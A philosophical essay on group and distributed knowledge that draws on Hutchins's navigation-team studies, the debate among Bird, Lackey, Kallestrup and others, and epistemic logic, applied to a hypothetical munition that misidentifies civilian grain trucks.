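While the Palau was entering harbor, an engineering breakdown disabled its gyrocompass. Without it, a sight gives only a landmark's direction relative to the bow. To get a true bearing, somebody has to add that angle to the ship's magnetic compass heading, then correct for the ship's own magnetism and for the difference between magnetic and true north. If the landmark is 40 degrees to the right of the bow, the compass reads 350 and the corrections are 2 and 14, the sum is 406. Subtracting 360 gives a true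 bearing of 046.

The order of the additions affects how many are needed. If the ship holds its heading, the heading and the two corrections are the same for all three landmarks. Someone who adds these three numbers first needs five additions per fix, instead of the nine needed to work out each bearing separately.

The sailors tried the steps in 13 different orders, according to UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, and nobody directed the changes from an overall view of the team's work. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a rather chaotic search that ended in a stable arrangement, much like one a good designer would have produced. Some of the changes came from conscious reflection, but the new division of mental work arose because each sailor adapted to what looked like the task at hand. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before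 any of its members did.

Of everything in these studies, this incident best supports the idea that an organization can have something that none of its members has. But the team found a way of working, and the knowledge condition concerns facts. A good routine for finding facts is valuable because somebody then learns them. Walkers can wear an efficient path across a field without any of them planning it, and few people would say that the walkers as a group know the path is efficient. The team could also try out its arithmetic on one fix after another, which a crew cannot do with a munition that destroys itself on its first target.

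### Does anyone aboard know where the ship is?

The plotter knows the ship's position, and so does the navigator who reads the chart. Seifert and Hutchins write that the plotter's job is to recover the direction behind each reported number and combine three of these directions "to fix the position of the ship". The plotter then has a true belief about where the ship is and good grounds for it. The belief also tracks the fact in Nozick's sense, because if the ship had been somewhere else, the reported bearings would have been different and the lines would have crossed there. Philosophers who discuss group knowledge often say that only the team knows the position, but Hutchins's own work contradicts this.

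On the open sea, one sailor does the whole job alone and knows the ship's position. In harbor, other people take the bearings, and the sailor depends on their reports. People learn most of what they know from someone else's report, so it would be odd if this dependence kept the sailor from knowing the position.

No one on the navigation team is aware of everything going on in the process at any moment, Bazerman writes in the *Review Symposium*. Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, calls the team's achievements "joint accomplishments, not attributable to any individual". In UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 4*, students have to explain how a group can act in a stable sequence when no member can represent all of it. The sociologist Bruno Latour goes further in a review from the same symposium, arguing that thinking is a property of the team, so it makes no sense for any sailor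 to say "I compute".

These statements are all about how the team gets its answer. Even if Latour is right that no sailor can say "I compute", the plotter can still point to the chart and say "we are here". A team member can know the ship's position without following all the work that went into finding it.

The popular version is correct for a short time in each cycle, after the bearing takers have read their scales and before the plotter has drawn the lines. The team then has everything it needs to work out the new position, but nobody knows the position yet. The grain-truck army is always in this state, because it has people who take readings but no plotter.

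The navigation example therefore gives little support to the organizational reading of the knowledge condition. It is a good example of the own-part reading, because one person's part is to combine what the others report. That person does not need to observe everything or understand every instrument, so the single-knower reading seems less demanding than its critics suppose, at least for a question as narrow as a ship's position.

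### How far a weapons organization resembles the bridge

The comparison works best for a small staff that plans an attack on a fixed target and has time to check its work. Like the bridge team, such a staff combines specialists' reports into one picture to make one decision. If two reports conflict, it can ask for one again, and it can appoint an evaluator. In the grain-truck case, an evaluator with the trial results, the traffic count and the weather report could have stopped the launch.

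Without one, no single person met all four conditions for catching the mistake. The tester, for example, had the necessary knowledge but no access to the launch plan.

The bearing takers stand outside and talk to the rest of the bridge team over an intercom, so the team does not quite share a room. The important thing is how much of each other's work people can see or hear, which Hutchins calls the horizon of observation. An army could get some of the same benefit by giving its analyst, operator and commander a common voice line. It might not get all of it, because the way navigators use their bodies may also help the team cope with disturbances. This is the main hypothesis of Hutchins's *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*.

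Some weapons crews work side by side. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe displays for Navy officers who make tactical decisions in a ship's combat information center. But the engineers and testers are not in the room. They are more like the chief boiler technician who told Hutchins that in 21 years on Navy ships he had never been on deck for an arrival or a departure. Technicians below deck carry out the bridge's engine orders without seeing the harbor.

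A plotter has usually worked as a bearing taker, an overlap the Navy seems to have got by luck. Careers overlap less among the people who build, test and use a weapon. A commander may once have operated weapons but has probably never trained a classifier or run a trial in dust, and a software engineer may never have served at all. A commander who receives a certificate therefore probably lacks the testing experience to suspect what it might leave out. An army would have to create overlap deliberately, and exchange postings and joint exercises could provide some.

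The bridge team gets quick feedback because it takes new bearings every three minutes, so it can correct its last fix before the ship runs aground. An army often learns slowly what it has hit. If the only camera at the scene was on the munition, the last image shows something the classifier had labeled a radar vehicle, and the army may record a success. If the target was actually an ordinary truck, even prompt news of the mistake would come too late for the people in it.

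Automation can take this advantage away from ships too. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 after its satellite receiver lost the signal from its antenna and then estimated the position from speed and heading. The screen still showed the crew a position, with nothing like a growing triangle to make them doubt it. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* uses the accident to argue that automation creates new kinds of error and delays their discovery.

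The munition's classifier produces one label with no second test to expose an error, just as a fix from two lines has no third line to expose one. Its designers could add a second test by requiring the munition to detect a radar signal before attacking. Suppose this test wrongly passed a truck 5 percent of the time. If the two tests' errors were independent, a truck in dust would pass both with a probability of 0.12 × 0.05, or 0.6 percent. The expected number of false identifications among 25 trucks would fall from 3 to 0.15.

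Independence matters here for the same reason as on the bridge, where all three bearings come from the same compass and share its errors. Dust that obscures one camera would also obscure a second, and both might mistake a truck for a radar. Dust would not affect a radio receiver in this way, but the munition would then ignore any radar whose crew had switched it off.

A navigation team can check two lines of position against a third, but not every question in an attack can be checked this way. A ship has one true position, and further measurements will converge on it. Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive is a matter of judgment, and three officers may agree about it only because they had the same training.

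Everyone near the chart can watch the plotter work, but secrecy rules deliberately limit each person to the information their own job requires. There is good reason for this, since a leaked list of the situations in which the classifier fails would be very useful to an enemy. But the same rules may keep that list from an operator who is working in one of those situations, such as dust. The company that built the classifier may also treat its test data as property, in which case the army can inspect the data only if a contract allows it. Either restriction removes access, and the other three conditions are of little use to someone who never sees the error.

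An enemy has every reason to interfere with whatever a weapon relies on, a problem navigators do not normally face when they use a lighthouse to find their position. If the enemy learns that a munition identifies targets by a certain shape and a radar signal, it can hide the shape, switch off the radar, or put a cheap transmitter on a truck so that both tests indicate the wrong target. Checks that were independent in trials may then fail together.

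An enemy also makes people hurry. Seifert and Hutchins warn that the stress of a heavy workload may lead people to make more errors and leave them less attention for noticing each other's mistakes. The bridge team they admired worked in peacetime and could slow the ship down.

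## Whether a group can know what none of its members knows

The navigation team is a poor example of a group knowing what none of its members knows, because its plotter knows where the ship is. Philosophers have invented better examples, in which either nobody or a computer does the plotter's job, and they disagree about whether the group then knows the result. The grain-truck army has no plotter either, so we can ask whether, on each account, it knew to expect three false identifications.

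### Adding up what the members know

On the summative account, a group knows something only if enough of its members know it, which in the simplest version means most of them. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took this view in 1975, arguing that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is only to say that all or most industrial workers are.

If only a university's senior managers know that it faces a deficit, the university still seems to know. Counting all members gives the wrong answer in this case, so Kallestrup (2025), in *Knowledge-Qua in Groups*, counts only operative members, the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's term for people with authority to decide for the group. On this version, a group knows something if and only if a significant number of its operative members know it. One person may be enough if that person has executive power.

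For a launch, the operative member is the commander, who knows only that the army has certified the weapon, so the army does not know to expect three false identifications. It may not know that the classifier mistook trucks for radars in 12 percent of the dust trials either, because the tester has no say in the launch. But the tester may have had a say in the certification, and the definition doesn't settle whether the knowledge of someone with authority over one decision counts as the army's knowledge for another decision.

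The operative-member version can also credit a group with too much knowledge. Suppose everyone who runs a tennis club happens to study logic and so knows that the library is short of logic textbooks. It sounds wrong to say that the tennis club knows this. It sounds just as wrong to say that the library committee knows it if every member does but they all keep it secret and claim ignorance when asked.

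Kallestrup deals with both cases by counting only what people know as holders of a role in the group. The knowledge must bear on the group's work, and the person must be able and willing to use it there. Suppose the commander grew up near the road and remembers the grain trucks. The memory has nothing to do with military service, but it bears on the launch, so it would count as the army's knowledge if the commander brought it into the planning.

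Kallestrup defends only half of the summative account, the claim that a group knows something if enough of its operative members know it in their roles and make it available. The other half, that a group knows something *only if* they do, would count against the case of the grain-truck army. Kallestrup sets that half aside and finds many of the arguments against it compelling. Kallestrup had already called the full summative view "ultimately unviable" in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (2022). So Kallestrup, who has done a good deal to repair the summative account, still thinks that a group can know what none of its members knows.

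### Agreeing on a view

Margaret Gilbert and Tuomela base their accounts of group belief on agreement among members. Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to letting it stand as the group's view, each openly declaring that they are ready to do so if the others are. Tuomela allows the operative members to accept a view on the group's behalf while the rest tacitly go along with it.

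Through joint acceptance, a group can know something that none of its members knows. Carter, in *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat*, imagines three experts who are asked to date a pot. They pool their evidence, follow the standards of their profession and conclude as a committee that the pot is from about 14,000 BC. All three are creationists who privately believe that the earth is less than 6,000 years old. None of them knows the committee's finding, because none believes it, but the committee knows it if joint acceptance is enough for group belief.

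Joint acceptance fits a committee much better than a targeting chain. The potters' experts met to consider one question. The tester, the analyst and the operator may never meet, and secrecy rules may keep each from learning what the others do. Nobody has proposed that the army should expect three false identifications, so nobody can have accepted it. If the army has jointly accepted anything, it is the certificate, so its official view is that the weapon is fit to use.

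Agreement is also weak evidence of truth. In one of Gilbert's examples, an appointments committee chooses a candidate whom no member ranked first. A targeting staff could similarly accept a view because everyone found it tolerable and the meeting had run late.

### Members who do not know, and members who have no idea

The pottery experts are aware of their committee's finding, though they do not believe it. Carter, following the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, distinguishes two claims that such examples tend to blur. The moderate thesis is that a group can know something even if no member knows it. The radical thesis is that a group can know something even if no member is aware of it, or, in Carter's words, if they are all "completely oblivious" to it.

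Carter says the moderate thesis is widely accepted among philosophers who work on groups. It is compatible with weaker requirements on the members, for example that they have at least accepted the claim together. The radical thesis removes those requirements too.

Saying that the grain-truck army knew what to expect requires the radical thesis, because none of the army's members had ever thought of the figure. Their case differs from that of the creationists, who considered a claim and rejected it, and from cases where members have doubts.

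### Bird: reports, filters and use

The best-known defender of the radical thesis is Alexander Bird. Bird (2014), in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, draws on distributed cognition, the approach behind Hutchins's ship studies, and on the sociology of Émile Durkheim. A paper of Bird's from 2010, which Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, quote, sets three conditions for a group to be capable of knowing:

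1. The group characteristically produces outputs that state something, such as reports or articles.
2. It has mechanisms whose function is to make those outputs true, or at least more likely to be true.
3. The outputs feed into social action or into further inquiry, by the same group or by another.

Science meets all three. Researchers publish findings, other researchers review them before publication, and governments and laboratories act on the results.

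The three conditions specify only what kind of group can know things. Lackey, Bird's main critic, completes the definition by adding that such a group knows a fact when the fact is true and the information is accessible to the members who need it. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, points out that Bird never offered a full definition, but accepts and defends Lackey's reconstruction.

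Bird illustrates the view with two imaginary scientists. Dr. Q. is a recluse who makes a discovery and dies without publishing it. Dr. N. publishes a discovery in a respectable journal, but the subject is unfashionable, and after some years Dr. N., the referees and the few readers have all died or forgotten it. Later, Professor O. finds the article through an index and cites it, and it becomes well known. Bird holds that science knew Dr. N.'s result the whole time and never knew Dr. Q.'s. While nobody remembered either discovery, they differed only in that Dr. N.'s was recorded in an article in a library.

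The report on the dust trials resembles Dr. N.'s article. The army writes reports, runs trials to check them, and uses them when it plans attacks. This report is on a server where anyone who needs it can presumably find it. On Bird's account, the army knows about the 12 percent. It also knows about the 25 trucks if the analyst has filed the count.

The three false identifications are a harder case because no document contains that figure, though the commander could have worked it out after a few telephone calls. If "accessible" covers whatever a member could find out this way, the army knew to expect them, but it also knew a huge number of other things that nobody had ever thought of. If the word covers only what somebody has already written down, the army did not know to expect them.

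A later passage in Bird's own 2010 paper, quoted by Hiller and Randall, supports the stricter answer. Bird says the essential thing is that the group's organization enables the knowledge to play a part in the group's life, for instance in its decisions, and not that the knowledge is accessible. Nothing in the grain-truck army's organization would have brought the error rate, the traffic and the weather together before a launch, so the army does not know to expect the errors.

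### The Population Commission

In *Socially extended knowledge*, Lackey (2014) rejects the radical thesis. Lackey's 2020 book proposes instead that a group has a justified belief only if some of its operative members justifiably hold that belief. If a corporation's board of directors decides what the corporation thinks, for example, some of the directors must hold the belief themselves.

Lackey also requires, in a passage Povich quotes, that the group's belief survive full disclosure of the relevant evidence and rational deliberation about it. The commander may have had every reason to trust the certificate. But if the tester, the analyst and the operator had disclosed what they knew, nobody would have gone on believing that the weapon was fit for that road on that day. So on Lackey's account, facts scattered among the army's members can undermine its justification for thinking the launch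 was safe, even though they cannot give it knowledge.

Lackey argues against the radical thesis with a case adapted from the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen. The 47 members of the UN Population Commission collect data for a report. Each works alone and enters figures into a computer, which calculates from them that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising. Nobody, on the Commission or outside it, is aware of this result. The computer automatically sends it to the *New York Times*, which prints it as the Commission's finding.

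It is tempting to say that the Commission knew the birth rate was rising. Lackey's argument against saying so uses two principles, which Povich states in full. One links knowledge to action: if someone knows a fact, it is rational for them, as far as evidence goes, to act as if it is true. The other links groups to members: a group does something only if at least one member does something that helps to cause it. The argument then runs as follows:

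1. Suppose the Commission knows that the birth rate is rising, though no member is aware of it.
2. It is then rational for the Commission to act as if the rate is rising.
3. The Commission can act only through its members.
4. The members have no reason to act as if the rate is rising. If they did so anyway, it would be luck.
5. So it is not rational for the Commission to act that way, and it does not know.

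Suppose somebody calls a vote on more money for programs that serve Latinos. Lackey thinks the members would vote no, since as far as they can tell nothing has changed. The finding in the computer would have no connection to the vote. The message to the newspaper does fit the finding, but Lackey doubts that sending it is an action, any more than an elevator opening its doors is.

Hiller and Randall answer that a knower need not be able to act on its knowledge in every situation. A person who knows the answer to a question may still get it wrong when caught off guard, and nobody concludes that the person never knew it. They argue that the same allowance should apply to a group, and that the group's structure and purposes determine in which situations it should be able to act on what it knows. The Commission exists to collect and report figures, so a surprise vote is a bad test of its knowledge.

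They also change the story so that the finding does guide a vote. Before the computer finishes, the members resolve that the Commission will vote for more money if the birth rate turns out to be rising, and against it if the rate is falling. The computer then casts the vote, or an intern presses a button without seeing the data. The vote now depends on the birth rate, but still nobody knows whether the rate is rising or falling.

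This does show that step 5 of Lackey's argument doesn't follow from step 4, because a group can respond reliably to a fact that no member is aware of, as long as the members have set up the response beforehand. It is a much weaker answer to the point about the elevator, whose doors also respond reliably to something because an engineer set them up to. Hiller and Randall reply that the Commission, unlike an elevator, is an agent with beliefs, but the dispute is about whether it has this particular belief.

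The appeal to purposes is also a weaker defense of an army than of the Commission. The Commission's ignorance at the vote is excusable because voting on budgets was never its job. But an army gathers facts about weapons and roads so that it can decide whether to launch. If a fact about civilians on the road cannot affect that decision, Hiller and Randall can't say that someone asked the army at the wrong moment.

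### Acting on a fact and merely acting in line with it

Povich defends Bird differently, arguing that "act as if" is ambiguous. A person acts *on* a fact when their knowledge of it helps cause the action, but merely *in accordance with* it when the action happens to fit. Someone who knows a bridge is closed but takes another road for the view acts only in accordance with the closure.

In Lackey's version of the Dr. N. case, scientists approve a drug that depends on the forgotten result without knowing that the result exists. Povich agrees that this would be irrational, but only because the article played no part in the approval. In Povich's view, it would be rational for science to act on the article, and this could happen through two automated systems. One searches old articles for sound results and finds Dr. N.'s. The other, which scientists trust with good reason, uses that result to recommend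 a drug. A scientist then clicks "approve" without hearing of the result.

The scientist who clicks is included to satisfy the principle that groups act only through their members. Povich admits in a footnote that the Population Commission seems to break this principle, because its message goes out without any member doing anything. The defense therefore works for the drug example but leaves Lackey's own example largely unaffected.

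Povich's scientist also knows more than the radical thesis suggests. The scientist doesn't know what Dr. N. discovered, but does know that a reliable system has recommended the drug, which is a good reason to approve it. In the version with the vote, the members of the Commission know the rule they adopted. Hiller and Randall acknowledge that members of such groups often know related facts like these. In a launch, the equivalent would be a commander who sees a red light and knows that it means "hold fire", whereas the grain-truck commander had neither the light nor the figures.

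### Knowing, and being able to find out

Lackey's other main objection is that Bird erases the difference between what a group knows and what it should have known. Someone who receives an envelope and has good reason to open it, but leaves it shut, does not know what it contains and can be blamed for not opening it. But if a group knows whatever is accessible to it, then it already knows what is in the envelope and can never be blamed for leaving it shut.

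Lackey builds a case on this that is very close to the grain trucks. Three officers work in the same unit of the Chicago police. One knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. Another, a neighbor, saw the boy leave home that morning in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. The third, on patrol in a park, saw a child of about seven in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man. Each officer knows only their own piece. Lackey attacks a reading of Bird on which the department knows that the child in the park was probably the missing boy. Yet it would be strange to ask why the department didn't act.

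Hiller and Randall accept that the department does not know, and say that the case refutes Bird's early emphasis on accessibility. A person who knew all three facts but never put them together wouldn't know the conclusion either. They replace accessibility with two requirements, given in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge* (2023). A group knows a fact only if it has a structure for gathering or collating information about that fact and the structure is working properly.

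Hiller and Randall then give the department such a structure. Officers must send their reports to a central computer, and when the reports on a missing child together provide enough evidence, a light goes on and a printer produces the result. A clerk hands the printout to the mayor without looking at it. They say that the department knew where the boy probably was, although no one in it did, and that people may hold it accountable if it failed to act. If the computer had broken down unnoticed, the department would not have known where he probably was, even though every officer would have had the same thoughts.

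This is a good reply to Lackey's objection because it lets one say that the original department did not know but should have. A department that looks for missing children ought to have a way to combine reports. An army that uses a camera-guided weapon near a civilian road should too.

But the reply requires giving up the part of Bird's view that made group knowledge easy to attain. Hiller and Randall say that a police department doesn't know about a clue in its archive if officers search the archive only occasionally. They still accept that science can know some facts that sit unread in journals, because searching the literature is a normal part of research. So whether the grain-truck army knows even the 12 percent figure depends on whether its planners routinely search the test reports. The army probably doesn't know the figure if the certificate exists so that planners don't have to search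 them.

Hiller and Randall do not think accessibility is necessary either. Imagine a society of 1,000 people who each memorize a different stretch of 1,000 digits of pi and who keep a list of their names in the right order. Hiller and Randall say that this society knows the first million digits, which no member could memorize alone. If the list burned, the society would immediately lose this knowledge, even if nobody noticed the fire. One may doubt whether this is knowledge or only an ability to recite the digits, which would take more than eleven days at one digit per second. The example still shows how much depends on the list. The army had people who knew the right facts, but no list for finding out whom to ask.

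Povich retains accessibility. Lackey had compared Dr. N.'s article to an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. The person with the letter on their desk is in a position to know about the crime but does not know about it. Povich replies that this comparison assumes what Lackey has to prove, and that the article is more like a memory that a person has but isn't thinking about. On this view, science has the memory and therefore knows what the article reports, while the scientists are only in a position to know it.

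The comparison with memory is somewhat persuasive for Dr. N.'s article, which states the result. It is much less persuasive for the grain trucks, because nobody ever learned that three errors were likely, so there was nothing to remember. Hiller and Randall usefully distinguish the two cases. Something a group has once learned can remain part of its knowledge even if retrieving it takes work, as when a network failure locks the archive for a day, but something it has never worked out counts only if the inference is very easy. Multiplying 25 by 0.12 is very easy, but bringing the two numbers together was not, because nobody knew they were related.

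### When the members believe the opposite

Lackey also considers people who act on the opposite of what their group supposedly knows. In a continuation of the Dr. N. story that Carter quotes, scientists who have never heard of the forgotten discovery come to believe it is false. They say so at conferences and approve cancer drugs that would be safe only if the discovery were false. Such a belief is normally a defeater, meaning that it counts against another belief strongly enough to destroy a claim to knowledge.

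Bird's supporters can say that the scientists' contrary belief destroys the group's knowledge. Science would then lose knowledge whenever enough researchers disagreed with an old article, and Lackey finds it arbitrary that what members think can destroy a group's knowledge when it wasn't needed to produce that knowledge. If Bird's supporters say instead that the knowledge survives, they have to accept that science knows one thing while believing the opposite.

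Povich argues that the forgotten article undermines the scientists' belief, rather than the other way around, because science has a reliable method, searching its own literature, that would have corrected the mistake. Povich thinks one could also do without defeaters and appeal to a rule that one must not believe what one does not know. On that account, the scientists have broken the rule, and the knowledge in the article is intact.

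This seems right as a criticism of the scientists, but it is less reassuring when applied to a weapon. The commander and the operator presumably believed that the certified munition worked in dust, while the server held a report that it often did not. On Povich's defense, the army knew about the errors in dust, its people were at fault for believing otherwise, and they launched because of that false belief. Carter argues that defeaters are just as much of a problem for the moderate thesis if a group's belief is whatever its members jointly accept, so switching from Bird's account to Gilbert's would not avoid the problem.

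### Group knowledge that stays in people's heads

Kallestrup takes a position between Lackey and Bird. A group can know what no member knows, but its knowledge must depend entirely on what its members think, how they deliberate, and how their roles connect them. Dr. N.'s article fails this test. When nobody remembers it, scientists would still believe the result if they came across it, but Kallestrup counts that only as being in a position to know.

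Bird gives an example in which a group may know something that none of its members knows. A physicist and a mathematician want to prove a conjecture. The physicist sets out to show that a certain claim is true, and the mathematician sets out to prove that if the claim is true, so is the conjecture. They have already written the paper's last step, which joins the two results. An assistant will publish the paper if and only if both parts arrive. The two researchers don't talk in the meantime, so when the paper comes out, neither of them knows that the conjecture has a proof, but Kallestrup says that the team does.

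This also gives Kallestrup an answer to Lackey's argument about action. Each researcher sends in a finished part, acting on something they know, and the two planned together how the parts would produce the paper. Publication is therefore no accident, even though neither researcher knows the result.

The weak point in the example is the assistant, who Kallestrup says deliberately draws the conclusion from the two parts. If the assistant also has good reason to trust both researchers, the assistant surely comes to know that the conjecture is true, so somebody on the team knows it. If the assistant only checks that two envelopes have arrived, the parts are combined in the prewritten paper and not in anybody's head, and Kallestrup wanted to do without that kind of help from documents. One could also say that the assistant does not belong to the team, but then whether any member knows the conjecture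 is true seems to depend on where one draws the team's boundary.

Kallestrup's other example depends on rules of evidence. A criminal jury hears strong and accurate evidence that a driver hit someone. Every juror has also heard, from a source usually reliable but wrong this time, that the driver was at home. The judge tells them to ignore this because it is hearsay. Kallestrup holds that the jury knows the driver is guilty, since by its own rules nothing counts against the verdict. The individual jurors, in Kallestrup's view, do not know it, because what they heard still gives them reason to doubt it.

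Lackey objects that the ban on hearsay is a legal rule about fair procedure, and that ignoring good evidence cannot put anyone in a better position to know. Kallestrup replies that a court that ignored its own rules would not be functioning as a court. Lackey's argument is stronger where weapons are concerned. Suppose a targeting staff has a rule against using unconfirmed reports, and every planner has heard such a report that families have moved into a building. If the report is wrong, the rule would allow the staff to "know" that the building is empty, even though they would have ignored the report just the same if it had been right.

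### What each account implies for the grain trucks

Most of the accounts agree about the original army example. They differ more about a version in which planning software combined the three facts and printed a warning that nobody read.

| Account | Did the army know to expect three false identifications? | Would it have known with the unread printout? |
|---|---|---|
| Summative, counting most members | No | No |
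| Summative, counting operative members | No | No |
| Joint acceptance (Gilbert, Tuomela) | No | No |
| Bird as Lackey defines the view, defended by Povich | Only if "accessible" includes what someone could work out | Yes |
| Bird, requiring a possible role in decisions | No | Yes, if the printout could affect a launch |
| Lackey | No | No |
| Kallestrup, 2022 | No | Probably not |
| Hiller and Randall | No, but it should have | Yes, if the army built the software for this and it worked |

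Most philosophers who believe in group knowledge require that something, whether a committee, an assistant or a computer, has put the facts together. Only on the most generous reading of Bird are scattered facts enough for a group to know something. Most of these philosophers' views would therefore count against a government that cited group knowledge to defend the launch.

The disagreement over the unread printout is real, and it is hard to see what further fact about the army would settle it. Hiller and Randall treat the printout as the group's knowledge. They also think that groups can know in several ways, through an operative member in one organization and through a machine in another, and they are willing to say that groups have only stand-ins for belief. Lackey would say that the army still did not know. Both sides could agree that the army was at fault for leaving the printout in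 the tray, and that the commander who gave the order had no more idea of the danger than before.

Even a structure that works handles only the information its designers planned for. Hiller and Randall stress that groups, unlike people, usually have narrow purposes and are built to handle particular kinds of information. Working exactly as designed, planning software that combined traffic with the clear-weather error rate would have put the expected number of false identifications on the day of the attack at 0.25 or less. A person who knew about the dust trials could have looked out of the window and realized that the clear-weather rate did not apply.

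## Facts that follow only when information is pooled

In epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with who knows what, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if that fact follows from everything its members know, whether or not their knowledge has ever been combined. The grain-truck army did know, in this very weak sense, that its munition would probably mistake trucks for radars.

### Eight situations, of which one is left

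The standard definition of distributed knowledge comes from the study of computer networks, in which each processor can act only on its own data. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) define member i of a group as knowing a fact if it holds in every situation that i cannot rule out. Call the set of those situations Pᵢ. The group has distributed knowledge of a fact if it holds in every situation that *no member* can rule out, that is, throughout the intersection of all the Pᵢ. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) credits the same rule to a 1995 work by Ronald Fagin and colleagues.

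We can check the truck case by hand if we reduce it to three yes-or-no facts, which allow eight situations. The army should expect several false identifications only in situation 1, which is the real one.

| Situation | Trucks on the road? | High error rate in dust? | Dust today? | Who can rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Operator |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Tester |
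| 4 | Yes | No | No | Tester, operator |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Analyst |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Analyst, operator |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Analyst, tester |
| 8 | No | No | No | All three |

The analyst, who knows only about the trucks, is left with situations 1 to 4. The tester is left with 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the operator with 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each of them has three harmless situations left, so none of them knows of the danger. If all three pool their information, only situation 1 remains, so the danger is distributed knowledge among them. If only two of them do, one harmless situation also remains, so they still don't know of the danger.

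The commander starts with eight possible situations. Each report halves the number, to four, then two, then one, so the commander needs all three reports to know that the launch is dangerous. A commander who thought the remaining situations equally likely would put the chance of danger at 1/8 at first, 1/4 after one report and 1/2 after two, and might sensibly hold fire before hearing the third. A single report that the road was empty would have been enough to rule out situation 1, the only dangerous one.

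Once the commander has all three reports, somebody in the army knows the fact that follows from them. Halpern and Moses call this change from distributed knowledge to individual knowledge "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock in a computer network, where processors are stuck waiting for one another. The processors have distributed knowledge of the deadlock from the start, but no single processor knows about it until they run a detection procedure.

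### Everyone's knowing and common knowledge

Halpern and Moses also define stronger states. Everyone in the army knows of the danger if a messenger tells each of the four privately. The danger is common knowledge if everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Announcing the danger on a voice line that all four are plainly listening to would normally make it common knowledge.

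The difference affects what people can work out. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father says so aloud and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. They both already knew what he announced, but without the announcement Alice could not have been sure that Bob knew it.

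Common knowledge is also hard to get. Two generals will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes attacking at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation, but then B needs to know that the confirmation arrived. No number of messages is enough. If some number were enough, the sender of the last message would have to attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the plan would have to work without that message. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that communication cannot create common knowledge where delivery is not guaranteed. Later work, such as *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023), has looked for variants of common knowledge that people can attain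 in such settings.

Calling off one launch does not require any of this. It is enough that one person who can stop the weapon knows of the danger in time. If the commander and operator are in different places, the order to hold fire may get lost, so the army can forbid the operator to launch without a fresh go-ahead. A lost message then prevents an attack, whereas under a rule of "launch unless told otherwise" it might lead to the deaths of some truck drivers.

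### Why distributed knowledge is too weak for control

Boddy (2014) points out in *Epistemic Issues and Group Knowledge* that any set of people has distributed knowledge, including everyone who happens to be in New York City. In the grain truck example, if one of the truck drivers takes the analyst's place, the driver knows that there are trucks on the road. The driver, the tester and the operator then have distributed knowledge of the danger, although they have never met and the driver is about to be a victim of the attack. So the definition doesn't require any organization, or even Bird's condition that information be accessible to the members who need it. It also applies to two databases that nobody has linked, a problem that comes up again with the Minab school strike of February 2026.

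A group's distributed knowledge never shrinks when people join, because new members can only add to the situations the group rules out. A government could therefore come closer to meeting a condition based on distributed knowledge just by recruiting people, even if the recruits made it harder for anyone to find anything out.

Boddy's remedy is to count distributed knowledge only when it answers a question the group's members share and those members regard one another as sources of knowledge. That would exclude the driver. It would probably exclude the analyst, tester and operator too, since they had no common question about this launch.

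The definition also assumes that pooling information takes no effort and that people reason perfectly. Each person knows everything that follows from their own information, and someone with everyone's information would know everything that follows from all of it. The table contains only the three facts that matter, which makes these assumptions look harmless. An army with 1,000 specialists who each know a different fact has more than 166 million possible combinations of three facts, and the definition doesn't explain how to find the dangerous one.

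Some logicians have tried to define how the members would share what they know. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares 12 definitions, several of which are equivalent. The definitions differ over whether members exchange statements or somehow merge their information directly, whether they speak in turn, and whether all of them or only one must learn the fact. But even a member limited to a single statement may join any finite number of facts with "and", so a tester could recite every trial result to a commander who has two minutes before a launch and wants to hear only about dust.

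Sometimes people cannot pool what they know by talking. Suppose one person can rule out one situation and another person can rule out a second, but their language has no words to distinguish the two situations. On the usual definition the group has ruled out both, yet neither person can tell the other which one they mean. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer (1995) construct such a case in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, and doubt that group knowledge is useful if members cannot combine what they know so that somebody ends up knowing it. An army can create the same problem by using a reporting form that has no box for visibility.

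The definition also doesn't mention time, so the danger is distributed knowledge at the moment of launch whether pooling the facts would take ten seconds or ten days. The analyst, tester, operator and commander also have distributed knowledge that the launch is dangerous and the commander doesn't know it. Galimullin and Kuijer explain that in such cases distributed knowledge concerns what was true before the information was pooled. If the four pooled their information, they would learn that the statement had been true, but it would now be false because the commander would know of the danger. Since distributed knowledge can include the commander's ignorance, it is a poor basis for saying that the commander, or the army, was in control.

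### When members' beliefs conflict

So far, everything that anyone "knows" has been true, and pooling it cannot produce a contradiction, because nobody with only true information rules out the real situation. Beliefs can be false, so pooling them can produce a contradiction. Suppose the commander takes the certificate to mean that the classifier rarely errs in dust. The commander then rules out situations 1, 2, 5 and 6. The others have ruled out everything except situation 1, so no situation is left. Every statement is true throughout an empty set, so by the usual rule the army now believes both that the launch is dangerous and that it is safe.

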